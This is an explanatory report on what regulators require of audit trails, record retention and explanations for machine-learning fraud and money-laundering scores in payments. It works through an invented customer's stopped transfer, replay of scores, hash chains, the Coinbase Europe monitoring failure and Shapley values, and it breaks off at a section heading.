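# Audit trails and explanations for machine-learning risk scores in payments: what regulators require

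## How a payment is scored and who must account for the score

Payment risk scoring uses a statistical model to rate payments for signs of fraud or money laundering. A payment service provider (a bank or another firm licensed to execute payments for customers) runs the model on the details of a payment to produce a risk score, usually an estimated probability. Older systems applied rules that analysts wrote by hand, such as a fixed limit on transfers abroad. A machine-learning model learns its weights from past payments whose outcomes the firm knows.

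A high score can hold up a customer's money or lead to a confidential report about the customer to the authorities, so lawmakers and supervisors expect the firm to account for the score afterwards. To do this, the firm needs an audit trail, meaning stored records that let someone reconstruct how it reached a decision, and an explanation that the person asking can use.

### From inputs to action

In the EU, Article 2 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389, the technical standard on how customers prove their identity when they pay, requires every provider to monitor transactions. The monitoring must consider at least lists of stolen or compromised credentials, the amount, known fraud scenarios, signs of malware in the session and, where the provider supplied the device or software, a log of its use. The United Kingdom kept the same wording. Firms add many other inputs, above all the customer's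 payment history.

The Payment Services Regulation (PSR), a new EU law that still needs Parliament's final vote, would keep that minimum and add a maximum. Under Article 83 of the compromise text that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in April, the payer's provider could use only data on the payer and the payer's usual behaviour, the account and its history, the transaction, the session, the device and the payee, plus information that other providers have shared about suspected fraud. A model could not, for example, use a customer's social media posts.

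The model turns the inputs into a score, and the firm compares the score with a threshold above which it acts. The firm sets this threshold itself and can choose a different one for each action. A low score lets the payment through, sometimes without strong customer authentication, the check that combines two independent proofs such as a password and a phone. Article 18 of the technical standard allows a provider to skip this check for remote payments that its monitoring rates as low risk. If the score is high, the firm can ask for more authentication, suspend the payment during a check, or refuse to execute it. It can also raise an alert, which passes the case to a person for review.

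### Before the money leaves, and afterwards

Fraud scoring has to finish quickly because an instant credit transfer must reach the payee within about ten seconds, and whoever controls the receiving account can empty it soon after. Since 9 October 2025, the Instant Payments Regulation (EU) 2024/886 has required most providers in the euro area to let customers send such transfers.

Article 2 of the technical standard does not specify when monitoring must happen. One questioner argued to the European Banking Authority (EBA) that ordinary monitoring need not run in real time because strong authentication already protects the payment, and that only the low-risk exemption requires real-time analysis. This was the questioner's argument, not the EBA's answer, but it shows how much room the wording leaves for interpretation. Article 83 of the PSR would settle the timing by requiring the payer's provider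 to monitor before it executes the payment and the payee's provider to monitor before it makes the funds available. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a summary of the political agreement, adds that the receiving provider must freeze any transaction it finds suspicious.

Monitoring for money laundering serves a different purpose and often covers many payments at once, days or weeks after they are made. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/849* (2015) requires it, and from 10 July 2027 the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation (AMLR) will apply directly to firms. Malta's financial intelligence unit (FIU), the FIAU, is the national authority that receives reports of suspected crime. Its guidance, *A Look Through the Obligation of Transaction Monitoring* (2023), describes a continuous review of customers' transactions that identifies the ones to report and shows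 the firm how each customer normally behaves.

Suppose that an account opened three weeks ago receives eleven transfers from eleven strangers and forwards each one the same evening. Each transfer may look normal to the bank that sent it, but the series looks very odd to the bank that holds the account, and an investigator there may file a suspicious transaction report (STR) with the FIU. In a fraud case the customer is usually the victim and the bank wants to talk to them, whereas in a laundering case the customer may be the suspect and the law may forbid the bank to say anything about the report.

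### Anna's payment

In this invented example, Anna sends 4,800 euros by instant transfer at 23:40 to someone she has never paid before. She uses a phone her bank has not seen before, and the amount is more than ten times her usual transfer.

Her bank uses a logistic model, one of the simplest kinds. It works with the log-odds of fraud, which are the natural logarithm of the probability of fraud divided by the probability of no fraud. The model starts from a fixed value, adds a number for each risk factor present, and converts the total *z* into a score with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

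| Factor | Adds | Running total | Score at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −6.0 | 0.002 |
| New payee | 2.4 | −3.6 | 0.03 |
| New device | 1.9 | −1.7 | 0.15 |
| Over ten times her usual amount | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Night | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.80 |

The unrounded score is 0.802 and the bank's threshold is 0.80, so the system stops the payment. A score of 0.80 corresponds to log-odds of 1.386, and Anna's total exceeds that by only 0.014.

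In the last two columns, a factor's position in the table affects how much it seems to add to the score, but not how much it adds to the log-odds. The new payee seems to add less than 0.03 to the score and the late hour 0.20, although the new payee has more than twice the weight. If the table had listed the late hour first, that factor would have seemed to add almost nothing. Anyone telling Anna how much each factor mattered has to choose a scale first, and most models in use are far harder to break down into separate factors than this one.

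### Why most stopped payments are honest

Fraud is rare, which limits what any score can achieve. In a hypothetical month, Anna's bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent.

| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,070 | 998,930 | 1,000,000 |

The system catches 70% of the fraud and stops one legitimate payment in a thousand. Of the 1,070 payments it stops, 70 are fraud, or about 6.5%. The other 1,000 are false positives, legitimate payments that the system stops or flags. The bank therefore holds up about fourteen legitimate payments for every fraud it catches. A higher threshold would stop fewer legitimate payments but let more fraud through. For half of the stopped payments to be fraud while the system still catches 70, the bank would have to cut its false positives from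 1,000 to 70.

Anna's score of 0.80 can be consistent with 93.5% of stopped payments being honest, because the training data can inflate scores. Fraud is so scarce that developers often keep every fraudulent payment and throw away most of the legitimate ones. If Anna's bank kept one legitimate payment in a hundred, the odds of fraud in the training data, and so the odds behind her score, are a hundred times too high. Correcting for this reduces her odds from about 4 to 1 to 0.04 to 1, a probability of roughly 4%. That fits the 6.5% average for stopped payments, since her score was only just above the threshold.

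An uncorrected score still ranks payments well enough for a threshold to work. But it is misleading if someone at the bank uses it to tell Anna, or a supervisor, that her payment had an 80% chance of being fraud.

Fraud is rarer among real bank transfers than in the invented example. The EBA and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* counts about 1,166,000 fraudulent credit transfers in the European Economic Area in 2024. That is 0.002% of all credit transfers, or 20 in a million, compared with 100 in the example. (For cards the rate is 0.015%, or 150 in a million.) With 20 frauds per million, a system that caught 70% of them and still stopped 1,000 legitimate payments would be right about 14 of the 1,014 payments it stopped, or about 1.4%. The true share would be somewhat higher, because the report's figures exclude fraudulent transfers that banks blocked before sending.

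Even at low rates, payment fraud of all kinds totalled 4.2 billion euros in 2024, up 17% from 2023, and credit transfers accounted for 2.5 billion of that. For Austria alone, the central bank, OeNB (2026), reports a provisional 50.8 million euros for the first half of 2026, up from 45.2 million a year earlier but down from 70 million in the second half of 2025.

The type of fraud matters as much to a model as its volume. According to the EBA and ECB, in 74% of fraudulent credit transfers by value in 2024, the fraudster had manipulated the payer into making the transfer. These victims pay from their own phones, so there is no new device to raise the score. Without the new device, the total for Anna's payment falls to −0.5 and the score to 0.38, and the payment goes through.

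### Who asks about the score

Anna wants to know why her payment did not go through and what she can do about it. An explanation such as "You have not paid this person before, and the payment came from a new phone" would help her more than "log-odds of 1.4", but it would also help a fraudster who had taken over her account avoid being stopped next time. Customers may also complain that the bank let a fraud through, since payers bore around 85% of the losses from credit transfer fraud in 2024. Under Article 83 of the Council of the EU's April text, the payer's provider would have to show the payer that both banks monitored the payment, or refund it. The bank would then need to account for payments that nobody stopped, which are nearly all of its payments.

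The investigator who opens the alert needs more detail than Anna, and needs it quickly: which factors raised the score, what the account normally does, and what happened to similar payments. In the invented month, about fourteen of every fifteen stopped payments are honest, so an investigator will be tempted to release the next one out of habit. One who trusts the score too much will confirm whatever it suggests. The explanation therefore has to give the investigator something to check. Whether the investigator really decides also matters legally, because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions made by a machine alone. If the investigator reports the case, the FIU's analysts need the facts about people and payments. The score is of little use to them, since 0.80 on one bank's model may correspond to 0.55 on another's.

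A supervisor, the authority that oversees the bank, cares less about Anna than about the table of 1,070 stopped payments. It wants to know who chose the threshold, who tested the model, and whether the testers were independent of the people who built it. It also wants to know whether the bank could reproduce Anna's score a year later, after two updates. In the United States, SR 26-2, a letter on model risk that the Federal Reserve issued in 2026, covers much of this.

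A single stored explanation will rarely serve all of these readers, but a firm can keep one full record and use it to produce a different explanation for each.

### How the rules bind

An EU regulation applies directly to firms in every member state, while a directive requires member states to write its rules into national law. A bank in Malta must therefore follow Malta's own money-laundering regulations and is bound only indirectly by the 2015 directive. A technical standard supplies detail that a law leaves open. The EBA drafts it and the European Commission adopts it as a regulation, which makes it binding on firms. Delegated Regulation 2018/389 was made this way.

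Guidance is weaker than law. It sets out how an authority interprets the law or what its inspectors expect to find. A firm may depart from it but should be ready to give its reasons. The EBA asks firms to make every effort to comply with its guidelines, and a national supervisor that does not intend to follow them must explain why. American agencies do not treat a departure from supervisory guidance such as SR 26-2 as a breach of law in itself, though examiners still refer to it.

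The fraud statistics above show how a requirement can move from guidance to law. The current payments directive, Directive (EU) 2015/2366 (PSD2), requires providers to report fraud data, and EBA guidelines specify which data. Under Article 82 of the PSR, a legally binding technical standard would specify the data instead.

The PSR is close to adoption. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, a wire report from 29 October 2026, says the Council adopted the package that day, and Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, found the 27 to 0 vote in the Council's own results. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) dates the adoption to 5 November. The later date may come from Parliament's procedure file, which Berryman explains lags behind the Council's register. Parliament's economic committee approved the text on 1 December, and the plenary vote is scheduled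 for 14 December. The main rules apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, so firms have until at least autumn 2028.

The main instruments stood as follows on 5 December 2026.

| Instrument | Jurisdiction | Kind | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Regulation (EU) 2016/679 | EU | Regulation | In force | Applies since 25 May 2018 |
| PSD2, Directive (EU) 2015/2366 | EU | Directive | In force through national laws until the new payments package applies | Applies since 13 January 2018 |
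| Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389 | EU; the UK has its own version | Technical standard | In force | Applies since 14 September 2019 |
| Instant Payments Regulation, (EU) 2024/886 | EU | Regulation | In force | Most euro-area providers must send instant transfers since 9 October 2025 |
| PSR | EU | Regulation | Council has adopted it; Parliament has yet to vote | Vote listed for 14 December 2026; main rules apply 21 months after entry into force |
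| Directive (EU) 2015/849 | EU | Directive | In force through national laws | Dates from 20 May 2015 |
| AMLR, Regulation (EU) 2024/1624 | EU | Regulation | Adopted, not yet applicable | Applies from 10 July 2027 |
| SR 26-2 | US | Supervisory guidance | Current | Issued in 2026 |

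## What must be recorded about each score

An audit trail is good enough if an outsider can reconstruct the case from it alone. Suppose that two years after Anna's payment, a court expert receives the bank's stored files but is not allowed to question the staff. The expert should be able to recompute the score of 0.802 (engineers call this replay), find the threshold the bank used to stop the payment, and see who handled the case afterwards and when.

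No EU regulation lists the fields that a score record must contain. Firms have to work them out from payments, IT security, money-laundering and data protection law, and some of these laws require a firm to keep data that others require it to delete.

### Anna's record

Suppose Anna tries to make a payment on 10 November 2026. The system refuses it, and she sends it again the next morning after an investigator phones her. A complete record of the first attempt would look like this.

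| Part of the record | What the bank stores |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | Payment number, session number, customer number |
| Times | Order received at 22:40:07 UTC (23:40 local time); score computed and refusal sent at 22:40:08 UTC |
| Inputs as the model received them | New payee: yes. New device: yes. Amount: 4,800 euros. Usual transfer: 412 euros. Local hour: 23 |
| Origin of each input | Source database, time of its last update, and any default used for a missing value (here none) |
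| Model | Version 7.2, the stored model file, starting value −6.0 and the four weights |
| Threshold | 0.80, in force since 1 October 2026, with the name of the manager who approved it |
| Score | Log-odds 1.4, score 0.802, marked as uncorrected for the sampling of the training data |
| Handwritten rules | Twelve ran and one fired: "night transfer above 3,000 euros to a new payee". Version of each list the rules consulted |
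| Reason codes (short fixed phrases naming factors that raised the score) | "First payment to this payee", "unusual amount", "new device" |
| Action | Payment refused, alert raised |
| Human steps | 08:12 investigator 4417 opens the alert; 08:20 phones Anna; 08:31 closes it as a false positive, with a written reason |

With this record, the expert can add the starting value and the four weights to get 1.4, then convert that to the score of 0.802. If the bank had kept the score to only one decimal place, the expert would find 0.8 next to a threshold of 0.80 and could not tell why the payment failed.

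The record should also include the eleven rules that ran without firing. A rule that raises no alert either found nothing or was not working, and nobody can tell which from a list of the rules that fired.

Anna's bank also needs records of the 998,930 payments a month that it let through, since the PSR would require it to prove that it monitored them. At two kilobytes each, a million records a month take up 120 gigabytes over five years, which fits on a laptop.

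### What breaks replay

A bank can't replay a score correctly if it stores only the score and looks up the inputs again later. By November 2028 Anna's payee is no longer new, because she paid them the next morning, and the bank has long known her phone. Her usual transfer has risen to 520 euros, so 4,800 euros is only about nine times as much. Only the late hour is left of the four risk factors. The total falls from 1.4 to −5.0 and the score from 0.802 to 0.007, so the expert would conclude that the bank had stopped a harmless payment for no reason.

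The bank can avoid this by copying the input values into the record when it computes the score. It can also keep a history of each input, with the dates when the fact became true and when the bank learned it. The second date matters when a value arrives late. Suppose Anna had used her old phone, but the service that recognises phones did not answer in time and the model treated the blank as a new device. A repair job later replaces the blank with "known device". The model now gives 0.38 on the stored inputs, but the recorded score is still 0.80. With both dates, the expert can see that the bank did not have the correct value when it decided.

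Time zones cause a similar problem. Anna paid at 23:40 local time, which is 22:40 in UTC, the international reference time that most computer logs use. If the bank's model counts the hours from 23:00 as night and the expert reads the logged time as local time, the expert will leave out the night factor and get a score of 0.60.

The bank also has to keep every version of the model it has used. Banks retrain fraud models often because fraudsters change their methods, and retraining alters the weights. Anna's total was only 0.014 above the threshold, so if retraining lowered the weight for night from 1.0 to 0.98, the new model would score the same payment at 0.799 and let it through. For a logistic model, keeping a version means storing a handful of numbers. For a model made of hundreds of decision trees, the bank needs the original file, the program that prepared the inputs and the versions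 of the software libraries. Even then, a different computer may round differently and change the last digits, so the bank should decide in advance how large a difference it will accept and treat the score stored at the time as the one it acted on.

### The traceability and logging articles

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), the technical standard on customer authentication, comes closest to requiring a score record. Article 3 requires providers to document their security measures, test them periodically and have them audited. This is to make sure that firms apply the measures continuously, according to the recital that EU Monitor reproduces. The auditors must know IT security and payments and be operationally independent, and supervisors can ask for the audit reports.

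Article 3 is stricter for providers that use the low-risk exemption in Article 18. An auditor must check their method, model and reported fraud rates every year, and the auditor must come from outside the firm in the first year and at least every three years after that. Article 18 also requires these providers to combine the risk factors into a score for each payment. The standard's most explicit rule about scores therefore concerns payments exempted as low-risk, and an auditor can hardly test the model without a record of those scores.

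Article 29 is broader and requires providers to make all payment transactions traceable, with "knowledge ex post of all events relevant to the electronic transaction" at every stage. Each communication session must have a unique identifier and a detailed log with the transaction number, timestamps and all relevant transaction data. The timestamps must come from a single time reference synchronised with an official time signal. The United Kingdom's copy of the chapter, *Common and secure open standards of communication*, has the same text.

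The wording of Article 29 suggests that a risk score counts as a "relevant event", because the article covers all events at all stages, and the score was the reason Anna's payment did not happen. A bank could argue that the article covers her order and the refusal but not the calculation in between, since the chapter is about communication between banks, customers and merchants, and a score that stays inside the bank is not communicated to any of them. But a bank that logs only the order and the refusal cannot explain why the payment was refused, so it is safer to log the score as well.

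The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, adds rules about the logs themselves and has applied to banks, payment firms and most other financial companies since 17 January 2025. The detailed standards under it are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which is in force. Article 12 of that regulation, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 12 Logging*, requires a firm to decide which events it logs, how long it keeps the logs and how it protects them from tampering and deletion. The firm must also be able to detect logging failures and must synchronise its clocks with a reliable source.

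The events that Article 12 requires firms to log include access control and change management. For Anna's payment, the bank should therefore have a log of who opened her record and who changed the threshold to 0.80 on 1 October. The article is meant to help detect intruders and misuse and does not cover inputs, scores or reasons, so a bank could comply with it fully and still be unable to replay a score.

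### Where the AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires automatic logs only for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or give them a credit score, except systems that detect financial fraud.

Anna's score does not estimate whether she would repay a loan, so it would fall outside point 5(b) even without the exception. The list is exhaustive, as the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) point out, so a use does not become high-risk by resembling one on the list. The exception matters more for tools that screen loan applications, for example by looking for forged income statements. Under the draft, the exception covers such a tool only if fraud detection is its main intended use.

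The draft also counts payment services, including a temporary overdraft that supports a payment, among the essential services covered by point 5(b). If Anna's bank, before executing her transfer, used a model to judge whether she could repay an overdraft, that model would be high-risk.

Money-laundering scores are also out of scope, but for a different reason. The European Commission says that the fraud exception does not cover them, because other EU laws regulate this monitoring and it is unrelated to financial fraud. They are out of scope because they do not assess creditworthiness, unless the firm links the system to credit scoring and intends it for both purposes. Losing a bank account over a suspicion of money laundering is arguably often worse than being refused a loan. That is an argument for changing Annex III, which the Commission can do by delegated act, but it does not affect how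 the present list reads.

The hardest case is a fraud score that the bank reuses for credit. Suppose the bank's loan model takes the number of Anna's stopped payments as an input. Paragraph 308 of the draft leaves a system intended for fraud detection outside point 5(b) "even if its output may be used for the creditworthiness assessment". Paragraph 75, however, treats several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences an individual decision, so that firms cannot escape the rules by splitting a system into parts. The two paragraphs are consistent if the bank built the fraud model to stop fraud and the loan department merely consults its output, in which case only the loan model is high-risk. If the bank designed the two as a single lending system, paragraph 75 would probably bring in both. Adding a human reviewer makes no difference, since classification under the draft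 depends only on the system's purpose.

These guidelines are not binding, and the consultation on them closed on 23 July 2026. The Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, an article by the privacy software company Secure Privacy. The EBA compared the AI Act with banking and payments law in 2025 and found no significant contradictions, but it looked at credit scoring, not fraud monitoring.

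Four articles of the Act apply to the records of a high-risk system. They distinguish the provider, which develops the system, from the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own loan model is both.

| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life, in enough detail to trace risks and monitor its operation |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
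| 26(6) | The deployer keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 86 | A person whom a decision significantly and adversely affects can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 12 sets minimum log contents, such as the input data and the names of the people who checked a result, only for remote biometric identification. A bank that wants to replay its credit scores must therefore choose to log the inputs. Articles 19 and 26(6) let financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. Article 86 gives Anna no right to an explanation of her stopped transfer. If the bank refused her a loan partly because of earlier stopped payments, she could ask what role the system played in the refusal.

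None of these rules fully applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI" of 8 July 2026, postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by then, and none on logging. According to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Those sections contain Articles 12, 19 and 26. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it depends on Article 6, which defines high-risk systems and which the amendment postponed, so Article 86 can have little effect before December 2027.

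### How long the bank must and may keep the record

Some rules set a minimum period for keeping records and others a maximum.

| Rule | What it covers | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive (EU) 2015/849, Article 40 | Customer and transaction records, until 10 July 2027 | Five years after the customer relationship ends | The same five years, plus up to five more if national law provides |
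| AMLR, Article 77 | Customer and transaction records, assessments of suspicion and copies of STRs, from 10 July 2027 | Five years after the relationship ends | The same five years, plus up to five more if an authority requires it in a particular case |
| UK Money Laundering Regulations 2017, regulation 40 | Customer and transaction records | Five years after the relationship ends, but no more than ten for a transaction within it | Deletion afterwards, with exceptions such as court proceedings |
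| US Bank Secrecy Act rules, 31 CFR 1010.430 and 1020.320 | Required records, suspicious activity reports and their supporting documents | Five years, for a report counted from filing | None |
| PSD2, Article 21 | Payment institutions' records for supervision | Five years | None |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Logs of high-risk systems, from 2 December 2027 | Six months | None of its own; data protection law applies |
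| GDPR, Article 5(1)(e) | All personal data | None | As long as the purpose requires |
| PSR, Article 83 | Data used for transaction monitoring | None | See below |

Money-laundering law requires records to be kept the longest because the five years begin only when the customer leaves. If Anna closes her account in June 2030, the bank must keep the record of her 2026 payment until June 2035. Under the directive, the two periods for the same customer can also differ between countries. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), the AMLR, give this kind of national variation as a main reason for replacing much of the directive with rules that apply directly.

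The duty to keep transaction records covers the details needed to identify a payment, such as the amount, payee and time, but not the risk score. The score goes into the money-laundering file only if the bank assesses the payment for suspicion, because Article 77 requires a record of each such assessment and the information considered, whether or not a report follows. American rules are similar. A bank must keep basic details of transfers of $3,000 or more, but must keep a score only if it supports a report.

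The GDPR principle of storage limitation restricts how long a bank may keep scores. It sets no number of years, so the bank must give a reason for each period it chooses. The obvious minimum for fraud scores is 13 months, because Article 71 of PSD2 gives customers up to that long to report an unauthorised payment, and the bank may need the scores as evidence in a dispute. National time limits for lawsuits can justify keeping them for longer.

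The PSR may set a firmer limit. The Commission's 2023 proposal for Article 83 would have barred providers from storing monitoring data for longer than fraud prevention requires, and in any case after the customer relationship ends. The Council and Parliament have since reworked the article, so firms should check this limit in the published regulation. If the limit survives, the bank would have to delete the data on Anna's phone in June 2030 but keep the amount and payee of the same transfer until 2035. If she then claimed that the bank had failed to monitor a payment she made in May 2030, the bank would need the data it had just deleted. The GDPR lets firms keep data that they need to defend legal claims, but it is unclear whether that would override a flat limit in a later, more specific law.

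A bank can reduce the conflict by giving each field in the record its own purpose and deletion date. Model files and threshold histories normally contain no personal data, so the bank can keep them for as long as it likes, but they are of little use for replaying a score once its inputs have been deleted.

### Showing that nobody altered the record

The expert also has to trust that the record is the original. DORA's logging article requires protection against tampering but leaves the method to the firm. Many firms use storage that nobody can overwrite, or prevent the people who run the model from editing its logs. A hash chain also lets outsiders check whether the logs have been changed.

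A hash function turns any record into a short number that serves as its fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint is calculated from both the record and the previous fingerprint. A toy version that covers only the scores, written in thousandths, starts from 1. For each score, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 17, adds the score and keeps the last three digits.

| Record | Score | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if Anna's score becomes 902 |
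|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 040 | 057 | 057 |
| 2 (Anna) | 802 | 771 | 871 |
| 3 | 310 | 417 | 117 |
| 4 | 115 | 204 | 104 |

Suppose an employee changes Anna's score to 902 to make the refusal look less marginal. Anyone who recalculates the fingerprint then gets 871 instead of the stored 771. If the employee also changes the stored fingerprint to match, the next one no longer fits, and so on to the end of the chain.

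An employee with enough access can recalculate every fingerprint after Anna's, which makes the altered chain consistent. The only trace is that it ends in 104 instead of 204. The bank therefore has to regularly give the latest fingerprint to someone outside its control, such as an auditor or a timestamping service. An auditor with 204 on file will see that the chain has been altered. An insider can still rewrite records added since the last handover without being detected.

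The toy function has only 1,000 possible results, so an employee could easily find a different record with the same fingerprint. SHA-256, a common function, has about 10^77 possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same fingerprint.

A bank can use a hash chain and still delete records if it stores the records separately and chains only their hashes. When a customer's data reaches its deletion date, the bank erases the record, and the rest of the chain can still be verified. Someone who knew roughly what the customer paid could try possible records until one matched the remaining hash, so the bank should add a random number to each record before hashing it and delete the number along with the record.

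A chain cannot show that a record was true when it was written. If the system logged the wrong phone, the chain preserves that error. It also cannot reveal a payment the system never scored, or a check that ran but did not work.

### Checks that did not work

Coinbase Europe, the Irish arm of the American cryptocurrency exchange, had this problem on a large scale. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Settlement Notice* (2025) sets out the facts, which the company accepted. Coinbase Inc., a sister company in the United States, ran its monitoring system, which checked transactions against 21 handwritten rules. Five of the rules compared the addresses in a transaction with lists of high-risk addresses, but three configuration faults caused them to miss some matches.

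Between 23 April 2021, when the Irish anti-money-laundering rules began to apply to Coinbase Europe, and 29 April 2022, the system failed to monitor 30,442,437 transactions fully. These made up about 31% of the company's transactions in that period and were worth about 176 billion euros. When Coinbase Inc. ran them through the repaired monitoring rules, 255,125 needed further analysis, and 184,790 of those needed a full review. Coinbase Europe eventually filed 2,708 suspicious transaction reports, on transactions worth just over 13 million euros. The suspected crimes involved ransomware, drugs and child sexual abuse material, among others, although the Central Bank of Ireland could not say whether any of the transactions was criminal.

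| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 October 2020 | The faults date from this day |
| 24 August 2021 | Coinbase Inc. finds one fault and fixes it by 8 September |
| 8 April 2022 | An outside review finds two more, which Coinbase Inc. fixes by 29 April |
| 30 August 2022 | Coinbase Inc. finishes running the old transactions through the repaired rules |
| 6 February 2023 | Coinbase Europe receives a document that describes the problem |
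| May 2023 | The review of the 184,790 transactions begins |
| 21 November 2023 | Coinbase Europe informs the Central Bank |
| 28 January 2025 | Coinbase Europe files the last STR |
| 19 March 2025 | The review ends |

Coinbase described the faults as three coding errors, which it said it fixed within two to three weeks of detecting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Irish Regulator Fines Coinbase Europe 21.5 Million Euros Over Monitoring Failures* (2025). The dates in the notice confirm that timing. But the fixes covered only new transactions, and the company took almost three more years to deal with the old ones. Some reports reached the authorities more than three years after the transaction.

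The simplest test of completeness is to compare the numbers of payments and score records each day. If Anna's bank executes 33,000 payments and has 32,900 records, it should look for the missing 100. This test would probably have found nothing at Coinbase, because the transactions did pass through the system and the other 16 rules worked. Counting alerts for each rule would have been more useful, since a sudden fall for one rule suggests a fault. However, these faults were already there when the Irish rules began to apply, so there may have been no earlier normal level to compare against.

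A more direct method is to send invented transactions that should trigger each rule through the live system every day and check that the alerts appear. These transactions have to be varied. Coinbase called its clean-up the "ERC-20 Lookback", after a common type of token on the Ethereum blockchain, which suggests that the faults affected only some kinds of asset. A daily test using only bitcoin might never have detected them.

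Outsourcing the monitoring made matters worse. Coinbase Europe remained legally responsible for it, but nobody there knew about the faults until well over a year after the American company had found the first one. Coinbase Europe had the document describing the faults in February 2023 but asked no questions until May. A firm that buys its scores from a supplier or another company in its group therefore needs its own access to the records, test results and log of known faults.

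The Central Bank of Ireland found that Coinbase Europe had failed to monitor the transactions properly, lacked adequate controls and failed to carry out the additional monitoring that the 184,790 transactions needed. It treated the late notification as an aggravating factor. It set the fine at 30,663,906 euros and reduced it by 30% to 21,464,734 euros because the company settled. The High Court has since confirmed the sanctions.

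## How reasons are computed from a score

Anna's record lists three reason codes: "first payment to this payee", "unusual amount" and "new device". Her bank's model produced only the score of 0.802. A separate program then worked out which inputs had raised the score and picked the matching phrases.

How hard that step is depends on the model. A paper from the Financial Stability Institute, which supports financial supervisors worldwide, calls a model interpretable if people can understand its inner workings, and explainable if someone can tell people why it produced a given output (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025, *Managing explanations*). An interpretable model is also explainable. If a model isn't interpretable, the firm has to analyse the finished model from outside, which specialists call post hoc, or after-the-fact, explanation.

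### Models that people can read

Anna's bank could take its reasons straight from the model. In a logistic model, each factor multiplies the odds of fraud by a fixed amount, whatever the other inputs are. A new payee multiplies them by 11 (e^2.4), a large amount by 8, a new device by nearly 7 and a late hour by 2.7. Anyone who has these multipliers and the starting odds can calculate any score the model would give.

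Pérez-Cruz and colleagues name two other readable kinds of model. A decision tree takes each payment through a series of yes-or-no questions. A generalised additive model adds up one curve per input, so the risk added for the time of day could rise gradually through the evening instead of jumping at 23:00.

Even a simple model can be hard to understand if it has many inputs. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the Singapore bank OCBC uses to find money mules, people whose accounts pass on stolen money. It has 280 inputs, many of which measure the same behaviour over 7, 30, 90 and 180 days. Someone could read every weight in a logistic model with 280 overlapping inputs and still not know how it would score a particular customer. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules.

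Readable models may also be less accurate. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained several kinds of model on 24 public datasets from many fields. Logistic regression averaged 79.2% accuracy, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, averaged 82.7%. Every model used its default settings, so tuning might shrink or widen the gap.

A model that ranks payments better overall does not always catch more crime. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) compared two opaque money-laundering models on 303,129 simulated instant payments, 44 of them confirmed as criminal. A neural network that traces money between accounts scored 0.17 on a standard measure of ranking, where 1 is perfect, and a tree model scored 0.005. But when each could raise only 200 alerts a day, both found 40 of the 44, and their expected costs differed by about 2%. A bank considering giving up a readable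 model should measure the gain at the threshold it will use.

### Shapley values

Zhang and colleagues describe models built from many decision trees as the dominant kind in deployed money-laundering systems. These are too large to read, and the usual tool for explaining them comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings when some players do well only alongside others. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied his solution to models, with the inputs as the players and the output as the winnings. Their method, SHAP, gives each input a share called its Shapley value:

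φ(i) = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here *i* is the input to explain, *n* is the number of inputs, and *S* is any set of the other inputs, including the empty set. The term v(S) is the average output when the inputs in S have Anna's values and the rest take values from a comparison group of payments. The bracket on the right is the change in that average when input *i* takes Anna's value too. The fraction is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before *i* when the inputs are switched to Anna's values one at a time in random order. The sum adds the weighted changes for every possible S.

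Averaging over the 24 orders in which Anna's four factors can enter removes the effect of order, which made her new payee seem to matter far less than the late hour. The calculation for the new payee below uses a payment with none of the four factors as the comparison.

| Other factors already present | Average rise in the score when "new payee" joins them |
|---|---|
| None | 0.024 |
| One | 0.121 |
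| Two | 0.365 |
| All three | 0.533 |
| Average of the four rows (Shapley value) | 0.261 |

The same calculation gives 0.229 for the amount, 0.206 for the device and 0.104 for the hour. All the contributions add up to 0.800, the difference between Anna's score of 0.802 and the score of 0.002 for a payment with no risk factors.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that give each input one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have three properties at once. The numbers sum exactly to the output. An absent input gets zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes as much or more in every combination of inputs, that input's number does not fall.

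### Compared with which payments?

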